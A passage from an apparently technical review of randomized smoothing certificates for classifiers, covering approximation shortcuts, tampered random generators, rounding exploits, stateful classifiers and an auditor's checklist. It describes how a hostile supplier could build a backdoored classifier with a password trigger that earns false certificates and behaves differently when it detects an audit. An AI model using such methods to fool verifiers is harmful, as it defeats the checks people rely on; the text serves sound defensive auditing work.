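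A small scheme on the same principle shows that this is possible. It converts an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255 to black and white by comparing each pixel with a threshold. Each pixel's threshold starts at its own fixed offset, and all the thresholds rise together in 256 steps, wrapping around at the top, so that each pixel meets every threshold value exactly once. The classifier g returns the majority vote of f on the 256 resulting images. Raising one pixel by one level crosses exactly one threshold, so only one of the 256 images changes. A total change of m levels, summed over all pixels, therefore changes at most m votes.

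If A wins by 240 votes to 16, it keeps winning as long as m is below 112, since each changed vote reduces its lead by at most 2. This holds for every f, even if the supplier knows all the offsets and thresholds. There is no sampling, so α is zero, and the verifier needs only 256 runs of f.

The drawback is that the certificate covers only changes that total at most 111 levels across all pixels. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by one level far exceeds that limit, although the ℓ2 norm of the change is only 0.11. An ordinary Gaussian certificate at σ = 0.25 covers this change once A's share exceeds about 67%. The scheme needs few noisy copies because a single number sets the thresholds of all pixels. Gaussian smoothing gives every pixel independent noise, so checking every combination is infeasible. Even with just two noise values per pixel, a digit would have 2⁷⁸⁴ noisy copies.

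### Replacing the votes with a formula

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gaussian noise but calculates its effect instead of running f on noisy copies. The method runs f once on the clean input x and computes how its internal features would respond to a very small change in x. It assumes that they respond to the noise in the same proportion. Under this assumption, the class scores are approximately Gaussian, and a further approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts them into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often A has the largest share, uses the count to compute the Clopper–Pearson limit, and puts that limit into the usual radius formula.

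The method cut the time to certify an image with a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, from 691 seconds to 1.4. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, its reported share of images correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5 was 81%, with a network trained without noise. Ordinary smoothing reached 41% with a network trained on noisy images.

Lin and colleagues say that their method preserves formal guarantees, but their theorem does not establish this. It bounds the gap between the Gaussian description of the scores and the Dirichlet distribution, assuming that the scores vary little. It does not bound the error from the earlier step, which treats the network as linear over the whole range of the noise. The binomial limit is then correct for samples from the approximation, but drawing more samples would only estimate the approximation more precisely, not bring it closer to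 f's votes.

Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that the error is large even for honest networks. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires A's share to be at least 84%. The formula gave the correct class at least that share on 81% of CIFAR-10 images. When they counted actual votes for a network trained without noise, the correct class reached 84% on only 0.8% of images. If both figures describe the same network, as the set-up suggests, most of the formula's certificates do not apply to g.

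Votes computed from the straight-line approximation also don't describe some other fixed classifier. The radius theorem compares the votes of one f at x and at x + δ, but the approximation is recomputed at each input, so a different function replaces f at x + δ than at x.

A hostile supplier can exploit this by building an f with constant scores favouring A within a tiny distance of x and constant scores favouring B everywhere else. A very small change at x then has no effect on the scores, so the formula predicts a nearly unanimous vote for A and a radius close to the maximum, as long as the method's separate allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights is small. Real noise moves almost every copy of x out of that region, so g returns B.

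With the password trigger, the formula can issue two certificates that contradict each other. The supplier makes f's scores constant around a clean photograph and around its triggered version, which lies at most 0.044 away. The formula then certifies the right class for the clean photograph and the attacker's class for the triggered one, each with a radius many times the distance between the two photographs. If a verifier ran CERTIFY on the same photographs at α = 0.001, the chance of getting contradictory certificates would be at most 0.002.

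## How software can break the guarantee

The radius theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, exact addition and independent votes. A program running CERTIFY can violate any of these assumptions without raising an error, because the radius formula accepts any vote count, however the program obtained it.

### Noise with the wrong distribution

The radius formula assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, even if the program draws different noise. Suppose the boundary of a two-class linear classifier lies 0.1 from the input, and a bug halves the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.125. The top class then gets 79% of the votes instead of 66%. With σ still set to 0.25, the formula gives a radius of 0.20, twice the true distance to the boundary.

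An attacker can cause such errors on purpose. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied an attacker who tampers only with the random number generator, not the classifier, the images or the certification code. They cite a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency got a generator with a hidden weakness into a published standard, and the company RSA made it the default in a software library.

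They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 votes each, first with a sound random-number generator and then with twelve altered versions that distorted the bell curve to different degrees. The table shows the version with the largest effect and the two that were hardest to detect. For each of its randomness tests, NIST recommends that a generator pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs.

| Generator | Largest overstatement of a radius | Images whose radius more than doubled | Correct answers lost, out of 374 | NIST frequency test passed, out of 1,000 runs |
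|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | – | 991 |
| Largest effect | 81 times | 18% | 87 | 0 |
| Hard to detect, first version | 18 times | 5% | 11 | 299 |
| Hard to detect, second version | 6 times | 4% | 5 | 309 |

The factor of 81 is so large because the correct radius was tiny. At this noise level, 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.80, so the image's correct radius must have been below 0.01. For 55% of images, the same generator either reduced the radius or raised it by less than a tenth. Even so, a verifier who relied on these certificates would have accepted a radius more than twice the correct one for about one image in six.

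Dahiya and colleagues' measurements show that NIST's tests can miss the attack on short streams of bits, a narrower claim than their conclusion that the tests miss it with default settings. The frequency test in the table checks whether a stream contains about as many ones as zeros. On streams of a million bits, this test and two others caught all twelve altered generators. The tests missed the two hardest to detect only on shorter streams, up to about 100,000 bits. NIST's guidance allows these tests to run on as few as 100 bits, so a careless tester could still miss the tampering.

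NIST's tests examine the generator's raw bits, but the theorem is about the noise that a program computes from those bits. Testing the noise itself worked better. Dahiya and colleagues ran six standard tests of whether numbers follow a bell curve, and all six rejected every altered generator when given 100,000 noise values. Thirty-three noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image supply that many, since each contains 3,072. No single test was reliable, however. One of the six also rejected the unaltered generator at 100,000 values, and another accepted an altered generator in a single run on 5,000 values. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using a suite of these tests.

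Dahiya and colleagues also suggest that a cloud service could replace the noise a customer has added with its own. The customer's certificate would still hold if the service receives only the noisy image and treats each call independently, because whatever the service does next is part of f, and the theorem covers every f. The danger arises when the service adds the noise itself and reports only a radius.

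### Seeds and generators in common frameworks

Most verifiers use the random number generator that comes with their machine-learning framework. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's pool of physical randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. Keras starts from the fixed text "global_seed" unless the user changes it. JAX requires users to supply a seed, so the seed's quality depends on what they choose.

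A clock is a poor source of seeds for a random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that even if the clock counts microseconds, someone who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about 10 million seeds to try.

A secret seed does not help much if the generator is weak. Only two of the 13, both privacy libraries, offered a cryptographic generator. One of these, Opacus, leaves it off by default because it is slower. On graphics processors, PyTorch uses Philox, a cipher-like generator that its designers weakened for speed. Dahiya and colleagues call PCG64, the default in the numerical library NumPy, cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues say that none of NumPy's generators is. An auditor should side with the second view, because passing statistical tests does not make a generator cryptographically secure.

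The frameworks also do little to check their noise. Their tests mostly confirm that the same seed gives the same numbers and that the numbers stay within bounds. Only JAX Privacy and a PyTorch module that no machine-learning function uses compare their Gaussian noise with a normal distribution.

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, to fix these problems without changing the framework's code. It first searches the source code for every function that draws random numbers, directly or through another function. RNGGuard then replaces unsafe calls when the program runs. In static mode, it supplies a generator seeded by the operating system wherever the program has not specified one, and enforces a cryptographic generator for training that must protect private data. In dynamic mode, it also tests the numbers as the program draws them and warns if they deviate from the expected distribution.

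Static mode lengthened one pass of ordinary training by 47%, from 15 to 22 seconds, and private training by 16.5%. In dynamic mode, the ordinary pass took 132 seconds. Testing only every tenth sequence, in parallel with the training, reduced the time for private training to about twice the normal time. The overhead for certification may be quite different from these training figures, because certification needs a new noise value for every pixel of every copy.

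RNGGuard protects better against careless defaults than against a determined attacker. Its dynamic mode tests samples of 100 values, but in Dahiya and colleagues' experiments, the test it uses for Gaussian noise needed at least 1,000 values to catch five of the twelve altered generators. The tool works by replacing functions in memory, and a supplier's program running in the same process could replace them again.

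### Rounding that reveals the original image

The theorem works because f cannot reliably distinguish noisy copies of one image from noisy copies of a nearby one. Voráček and Hein found that floating-point rounding can make the two distinguishable.

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds each sum to fit. On a machine that keeps three, a bright pixel of 0.824 plus noise of −0.787 gives 0.037. Noise large enough to bring the bright pixel close to zero has exactly three decimals, so the result has at most three. A black pixel of 0 plus noise of 0.0374 gives 0.0374, which has four. Anyone who sees 0.0374 can therefore rule out the bright pixel. Real machines keep more digits, in binary, but the same thing happens in the last few bits.

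Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. They ran the usual certification with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes at the input 210/255, or about 0.82. Every vote went to class 1, and the program reported a radius of 1.26. The input 0 is only 0.82 away, well inside the certified ball, but class 1 got 46% of the votes there, so g gives a different answer. Sampling error cannot explain this, because 46% of 100,000 votes is about 25 standard errors below half. The radius of 1.26 comes from a simplified, conservative confidence limit, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would have given 1.9.

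For a single number, the rounded noisy values from two inputs still overlap considerably, but an image has thousands of numbers, and each can help show which input a noisy copy came from. For most brightness levels, Voráček and Hein found another level at most two steps away that could not have produced at least 1% of the first level's noisy values. If half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the image could also have come from its altered neighbour is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The two images are no more than 0.43 apart, and with exact arithmetic and σ = 1, their noise distributions would share 83% of their probability. On a real computer the overlap can be so small that 100,000 votes at one image may contain no information about the other.

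For their main result, they merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two and built a classifier for 1,000 test images. Standard certification at σ = 1 and α = 0.001 gives every image the correct class and a radius of 3, yet every image has a counterexample within distance 1. Part of the construction recognises noisy copies of known images, which a network can do with ordinary linear and ReLU layers.

A supplier who knows the test images could use this classifier for them and a normal network for all other inputs. The product would then work as expected in ordinary use and still get impressive false certificates in the audit. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software lowered emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Keeping the test images secret makes the trick harder but does not rule it out. A classifier can apply the one-number check to a single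 pixel, which gives every image with the right brightness at that pixel a false radius of 1.26.

### A sound way to draw the noise

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius would not fix this, since the error in the one-number example is more than 0.4. Voráček and Hein first consider rounding each noisy image coarsely before f sees it, which removes the telltale last bits. But a rounding error could still move a value from one coarse level to another. They estimate that about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images would be safe from this, but only 86% of ImageNet photographs. The standard routines that generate Gaussian noise also make rounding errors, which nobody has bounded.

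Their solution draws the rounded noise directly and never computes an unrounded version:

1. Before any certification, the program uses high-precision arithmetic to calculate how likely Gaussian noise is to round to each whole number of brightness steps. It stores the results as a table of thresholds.
2. For each pixel of each copy, it tosses a fair coin 64 times, reads the tosses as one large whole number and looks up the corresponding noise in the table.
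3. It adds this noise to the pixel's brightness, also counted in whole steps, and caps the result at fixed limits far outside the normal range.
4. It runs f on the resulting image.

Adding whole numbers of this size causes no rounding error. The rounding to brightness steps and the capping depend only on the noisy image, so they can count as part of the base classifier under the theorem. The certificate then covers the smoothed version of this combined classifier, so the bank must use that version for its decisions too.

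Sixty-four tosses cannot represent every probability exactly, and in rare cases the number they produce falls right on a threshold. In a run with 100,000 copies of an ImageNet-sized photograph, the chance of this happening even once is below four in a million. The program can detect such a draw and count that vote against the class it is trying to certify.

With the new procedure, the one-number classifier gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample at 0.82. For ordinary networks tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the shares certified by the old and new procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at each of nine radii and four noise levels. Rounding errors therefore do not seem to inflate the certificates of networks trained in the usual way. But as Voráček and Hein point out, the lack of a counterexample does not prove that the old procedure is correct, and a hostile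 supplier can create one deliberately.

The extra running time depends on whether the verifier may reuse noise. The table has to be calculated once for each noise level, which takes a few minutes. If all images share the same noise, the new procedure is practically as fast as the old one. With the fresh noise that a bank facing attackers needs, it takes about three times as long as the old one for a CIFAR-10 image and about 15 times as long for an ImageNet photograph. The authors regard the slow sampling as an implementation issue.

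The timings also depend on the assumption that PyTorch's standard generator produces fair coin tosses. A verifier who distrusts the supplier should replace it with a cryptographic generator, which will increase the running time.

The method suits images because their brightness values come in steps. Other inputs may first need rounding to a grid, though a loan application that gives age in years and income in whole dollars already lies on one. If the verifier certifies the rounded input and subtracts its distance from the original from the certified radius, the remaining radius is valid for the original. For an input of 3,072 numbers and a grid spacing of 0.001, rounding reduces the radius by at most 0.028.

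### A disputed attack on smoothing

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) had earlier reported rounding attacks on several kinds of certificate. Their clearest results concern linear classifiers, whose exact radius is given by a simple formula. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large, and the attack searches for a counterexample between the true radius and the computed one. When they measured the size of a change with the usual computer arithmetic, the attack succeeded against about half of randomly generated linear classifiers. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on that size instead, it still succeeded against about 5%.

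Jin and colleagues also attacked a smoothed classifier that told handwritten zeros from ones, and reported success on up to 21% of certified images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and doubt that it shows false certificates. For each image, Jin and colleagues tried 1,000 altered versions and counted a success if any version lost a majority vote, without checking whether the loss was statistically significant. A class with a true share of 60% gets fewer than 50 votes out of 100 in about 1.7% of polls, so among 1,000 versions some would almost certainly appear to flip the answer.

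The reported figures fit this explanation. At the noise level with the highest success rate, raising the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 cut the rate from 21% to under 5%, whereas more votes would make a true counterexample easier to confirm. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability α. The evidence that rounding can make smoothing unsound therefore comes from the constructions by Voráček and Hein, where the vote shares are too far from one half for chance to matter.

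Interval arithmetic, the defence that Jin and colleagues propose, is still useful for the last step of certification. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true value, and the program then reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success to zero on the random linear classifiers. A smoothing program can calculate its confidence limit and radius the same way, but this cannot correct votes taken under badly rounded noise.

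### A classifier that remembers

A classifier that stores information about earlier calls breaks the independence of the votes, and it can also use that information to detect an audit. Certification sends 100,000 noisy copies of one image, while an everyday prediction may need only 100. After a run of 100,000 copies, the classifier can give consistent answers for the images that follow, then switch to the attacker's answers once the runs become short again.

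Software can also have the same fault by accident. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values. In training mode, these layers use the average over all the images in the current batch, so the network's answer on one noisy copy depends on the other copies in the batch. If someone forgets to switch the network out of training mode, the votes are no longer independent.

As an extreme case, suppose f processes copies in batches of 1,000 and tosses one fair coin per batch to label every copy in it A or B. Each copy has a 50% chance of an A, but the 100,000 votes contain only 100 independent coin tosses. A wins at least 51 of the 100 batches in about 46% of runs. The lower limit for A's share then exceeds the true 50%, although the verifier believes the chance of this is 0.1%.

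A verifier can test whether a classifier remembers earlier calls by storing some of the noisy copies and running them again later, one at a time and in a different order. A classifier with no memory or randomness should give the same answers, apart from rare near-ties where tiny hardware differences matter. But matching answers are weak evidence, because a classifier that changes its answer after a million calls would pass a test that stops at 200,000. It is safer to make memory impossible by accepting only a file of weights and running it with the verifier's own code, using layers that store nothing between calls. If the supplier will only deliver a program, the verifier should run it without a clock, network access or writable storage, and restart it from the same saved state for each copy. A program that needs randomness can receive a fresh random seed with each call.

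### Checklist for an auditor

1. Freeze the model. Record a cryptographic hash of everything the supplier delivered, and check that the deployed version has the same hash. Confirm that nothing carries over from one call to the next and that the network is not in training mode.
2. Add the noise on the verifier's own machine, and send f only the noisy image. The request should not reveal the seed, the position of the copy in the run or whether this is a test.
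3. Use a cryptographic generator with a secret seed from the operating system, drawn after the model and input are fixed. Do not accept a framework's default seed. Test at least 100,000 noise values with several tests for the bell curve, and check that their standard deviation equals the stated σ.
4. Draw noise that is already rounded, as Voráček and Hein do, and round the confidence limit and the radius down.
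5. Prepare inputs identically in testing and in use, and state the units of the radius. Many programs divide brightness values by a constant before running the network. If the constant is 0.25 and the program adds noise after the division, a radius of 0.57 applies to the rescaled image and is only 0.14 in the original units. Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range is harmless if the program always does it, but clipping them only during the test would certify a different g.
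6. Certify on the software and hardware that will make the decisions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed, for deterministic verifiers, that a network can pass verification and behave differently in deployment because the order or precision of its calculations has changed.
7. Run the whole program on cases with known answers. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius should exceed the distance to the boundary in at most a share α of runs. This test exposes a wrong noise level or a mistake in the units, and the one-number classifier of Voráček and Hein exposes unsound rounding.

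## Reading a certificate: one input, one norm, one radius

Suppose a verifier runs CERTIFY on a photograph with α = 0.001, the software is sound, and the program returns "class A, radius 0.5". The verifier may conclude that g returns A for every image less than 0.5 away from this photograph in the ℓ2 norm, accepting a risk of at most 0.001 that the noise draws produced a false certificate.

Each photograph needs its own certificate. Another photograph of the same object may get a radius of 0.05, or none at all. The first photograph's certificate covers the second only if the second lies inside the certified ball, and separate photographs are almost never that close together. Raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 1.5.

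The certificate also does not show that A is the right class. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 55% of images at radius 0.5, but only 48% of images were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in eight was for a wrong label. With a larger network, the figures were 68% and 52%, so about one certificate in four was for a wrong label. Most of the additional certificates were for wrong labels.

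### What a radius allows in an image

Papers usually state radii for brightness values scaled to between 0 and 1, so one step on the 0 to 255 scale is 1/255. Changing m values by k steps each gives an ℓ2 norm of k√m/255. The table shows how much several values can change by the same amount before the change reaches the edge of the ball.

| Radius | One value | 1,000 values | All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image | All 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image |
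|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 steps | 4 steps | 2.3 steps | 0.33 steps |
| 1.0 | 255 steps | 8 steps | 4.6 steps | 0.66 steps |
| 3.0 | 255 steps (full range) | 24 steps | 13.8 steps | 2.0 steps |

Many attack studies let every pixel value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, a change that is hard to see. The L2 norm of such a change can reach 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12 on an ImageNet photograph, so a radius of 3.0 on the photograph is only a quarter of what full protection against this attack would need.

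### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink as images grow

An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers changes of up to ε in each of the input's d values. These changes form a cube whose corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the input, so a Gaussian certificate with ℓ2 radius R gives an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

A different kind of noise might be expected to do better, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the possible gain is limited. They assume that the verifier adds independent noise from one continuous, symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ to every value, and knows only the top two vote shares, with p_A at least 1/2. The largest ℓ∞ radius that the verifier can then certify is at most

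(σ/(2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

The proof uses a classifier that adds up the values of the noisy image and answers A if the total is low and B if it is high. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. The noise typically moves the total by about σ√d, because positive and negative draws largely cancel. A shift on the order of σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the winner. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the same effect in weighted sums.

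For a two-class vote of 99 to 1 at σ = 0.25, the limit is 8.1 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 steps on the larger image. Gaussian noise certifies 2.7 and 0.38 steps, so no other independent noise can certify more than about three times as much at this vote share. A second theorem covers a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. In high dimensions, no noise in this family improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor, even when the vote is nearly unanimous.

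*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the barrier to any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote. The result covers two-class problems and leaves open whether an equally strong barrier exists for more classes.

In Kumar and colleagues' formula, the barrier would disappear if σ grew in proportion to √d. But brightness values stay between 0 and 1, so that much noise would eventually make the picture unrecognizable. Larger images tolerate somewhat more noise. If someone enlarges an image to twice its width and height without adding detail, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the verifier can double σ. Fine detail that exists only at the higher resolution isn't repeated across pixels in this way.

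For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius is about 5σ for images of any size, despite a stronger claim that even this radius shrinks as 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites the limit as 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a fraction of the noise about equal to A's share of the vote. That ball's radius is roughly σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel. Xia and colleagues set σ to 1/√d in their illustration, which is why it shows a decline.

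### Using more than the vote share

The barrier applies when the verifier knows only the vote shares under one noise distribution. Double sampling avoids it by also counting votes under a second distribution. Li and colleagues prove that for large enough d this certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d, provided f is right on essentially all noise below a certain length. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink as the image grows but is small, about 1.3 brightness steps at σ = 0.25. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, the formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.1σ, less than the 1.28σ that ordinary smoothing certifies from a 90% vote.

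Xia and colleagues instead split the image into two interleaved half-size images. A separate classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and g picks the class with the highest average share. If A's shares are p₁ and p₂, the radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With a 90% vote share in both halves, the radius is 1.81σ instead of 1.28σ. It is larger because neither classifier sees the whole image, which rules out the worst-case classifier in the ordinary proof. A verifier who distrusts the supplier must therefore keep the two classifiers from exchanging information. However, seeing only half the pixels may lower each classifier's vote share.

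### Other noise for other kinds of change

With Gaussian noise, the certified region is an ℓ2 ball because the noise density depends only on ℓ2 distance from the input. Laplace noise suits the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. Its density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z|/b), so moving the input by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/b). An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers every change with an ℓ1 norm below R, because a change's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm.

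In a comparison by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the better of two Laplace methods correctly classified and certified 60% of images at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 7% at radius 3.0. Uniform noise reached 70% and 29%. Lin and colleagues report higher figures for their own method, but those figures depend on the straight-line approximation and do not certify g.

Uniform noise does badly against ℓ∞ changes. If the noise ranges from −b to b in each of the d coordinates, Kumar and colleagues' limit on the certified radius is 2b/d, whatever the votes. For ℓ1 changes the limit is 2b for any d. The verifier therefore has to choose the noise to suit the kind of attack.

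Brightness steps can't measure the replacement of a word, so a text certificate counts changed words. Suppose the noise hides each word of a message with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces k words. With probability 0.9ᵏ, the noise hides all k of them, and f receives the same input from the original and the altered message. A's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If A has 95% of the vote, it keeps at least 54% after any five replacements. The same calculation works for pixels, whatever new values the attacker gives them.

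Hiding words in place works poorly against insertions and deletions, because they shift everything that follows. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of the sequence and certifies the prediction against up to a certain number of edits. It uses malware detection as its case study. If the attacker only makes substitutions, its lower bound on the vote share is the same as in the hidden-word calculation.

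Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge and usually produces an ℓ2 change far larger than the certified radius. A verifier can instead add Gaussian noise to the rotation angle and use the radius formula to certify a range of angles. This would be exact if two rotations in a row had the same effect as one rotation by the combined angle. On a pixel grid they generally don't, because software has to estimate values between pixels, so the certificate also needs a limit on the resulting error.

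A patch can change a small area by any amount. Turning a 20 by 20 square from black to white affects less than 1% of a 224 by 224 photograph but has an ℓ2 norm of 35. One defence shows f one vertical strip at a time, 20 pixels wide, and takes the majority vote over all 224 positions, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most 39 strips, so if A leads by more than 78 votes, it wins wherever the patch is. This certificate involves no random sampling, but f must recognise objects from narrow strips.

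### Changing text and images together

Some systems read several kinds of input at once. A harmless picture and a harmless caption can form a hateful message together, so a safety filter has to judge the pair. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certificate for the caption and one for the picture cannot, in general, be combined into a certificate for the pair.

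For example, suppose A has 90% of the vote, the text noise hides each word with probability 0.7, and the picture gets Gaussian noise. Replacing one word leaves A with at least 60%, and moving the picture by σ leaves it with at least 61%, so neither change alone alters the prediction. Making both changes can reduce A's share to 37%, because both certificates rely on the same margin above 50% and the combined effect can exceed it.

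Delattre and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, also used in the radius proof, to noisy text-image pairs to find the joint worst case. With text noise alone, many outcomes tie in the lemma's ranking, and the worst-case classifier may have to split a tied group. Adding Gaussian noise to the image breaks the ties, so the verifier only has to solve an equation in one unknown for each permitted change to the text.

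The method was tested on a safety filter for memes, against an attacker who adds words at the end of the text and alters the image. On 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the average image radius was 3.99 when only the image could change and 3.76 when the attacker also added one token (a word or part of a word). The average certified number of added tokens was 3.07. It fell to 0.33 if the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe message safe.

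For these certificates, the filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. With 10,000 votes and α = 0.01, four "unsafe" votes are enough to show that the proportion exceeds this threshold. The certificate guarantees that an attacker cannot hide content the filter has flagged, but such a low threshold can cause false alarms. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate.

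In a test on census records, which mix numbers and categories as loan applications do, the same method correctly certified over 30% of records at a distance of 1.9 in the rescaled numerical fields when no category could change. It certified none beyond 0.75 when two categories could change.

### Certified accuracy, in 2019 and since

Researchers compare classifiers by certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. Using 500 ImageNet test images, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The remaining 51% at radius 0.5 include images that g misclassified and images for which CERTIFY could not establish a large enough radius, so an attacker cannot necessarily fool g on all of them.

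This average describes images like those in the test set and gives no guarantee for a particular photograph. With only 500 test images, its 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The two figures also come from different classifiers, because Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius, 0.25 for radius 0.5 and 1.0 for radius 3.0. The classifier for the larger radius got only 44% of ordinary images right, compared with 67% for the other.

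Much of the later improvement comes from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy and passes it to an ordinary image classifier. The two networks together count as f, so the theorem applies unchanged. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64% for this approach at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 52% with what appears to be the same pair of networks, noise level and number of votes, so small differences between figures from different papers mean little.

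*LipNeXt* (2026) presents a deterministic alternative and objects that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image and sometimes issues false certificates. Its two-billion-parameter network certifies an image in one run. In figures that Zargarbashi and colleagues collected, it correctly certified 41% of images on ImageNet at radius 0.14, while smoothing a much smaller ResNet-50 correctly certified 56%.

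### A noise level that depends on the image

The best noise level depends on both the image and the radius, so a verifier might want to choose σ separately for each image. The ordinary proof does not cover this, because it assumes the same σ at x and x + δ.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that the assumption matters most in high dimensions. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, and noise at σ = 0.26 about 101. Individual draws vary by only about 0.2, so the length almost perfectly identifies which level the verifier used. An adversarially chosen f could return A at one level and B at the other. If σ differs even slightly between two neighbouring images, the votes at one are therefore very weak evidence about the votes at the other.

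Sun and colleagues therefore require σ to stay constant near the image and certify that it does. A second network chooses σ from a short list of noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The verifier smooths this network too, using a fixed noise level, and gets a radius within which its choice cannot change. Inside that radius, g behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with one σ, so the usual theorem applies. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii. The failure probabilities add up, so Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each certificate to keep the total at 0.001. Neither proof requires any assumptions about the networks, so both networks may come from an untrusted supplier.

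The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2019 column uses the best σ for each radius, and the other columns use a denoiser.

| Radius | 2019 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | σ chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64% | 48% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52% | 37% | 48% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24% | 17% |

Choosing σ for each image gives one classifier that works at all three radii, but at every radius in the table one of the fixed levels does better. A bank that needs protection at one known radius would do better with a fixed σ chosen for that radius. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 9% to 17% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but these are relative gains over an earlier method that also varies the noise. On CIFAR-10, choosing σ for each image raised the certification time from 14 to 23 seconds.

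### From single inputs to a whole distribution

Certifying every input takes a lot of computation, so some researchers settle for a guarantee about most inputs. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample many images and record two numbers for each: f's confidence in its answer, and the distance to the nearest altered image that gets a different answer. For each confidence level, they then list the shortest distance they found among images with at least that confidence. For a new image, the user only has to run f once and look up the distance for its confidence.

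The main version uses a sample of 989,534 images. With probability 99%, fewer than 1% of images above any given confidence level are less robust than the list indicates, provided at least 1% of all images reach that level. The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or classes, because the method uses only two numbers per image. The guarantee held on test data in 211 of 230 trials. Unlike smoothing, the method describes f itself.

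The list's usefulness depends on how the verifier measures the distances. The main version runs an attack that follows the network's gradients, so the guarantee covers only what the attack can find. That attack would almost certainly miss the 128-bit password trigger, even though every photograph has a triggered version nearby. Blohm and colleagues also used a formal verification tool, which proves that no closer failure exists. They ran it on smaller networks, with 31,635 images and a limit of 5% instead of 1%.

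The guarantee is also sensitive to changes in the inputs. If the probability of some event differs by up to 0.001 between the sampled images and later ones, Blohm and colleagues' formula raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At a difference of 0.005, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificates, which replace most of the votes with one noisy run, allow for changes to the input within a stated radius, but they work best at small radii. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the proxy covered 29% of images at radius 0.5, against 55% for the full certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no proxy result at radius 0.75, where the full certificate covered 46%.

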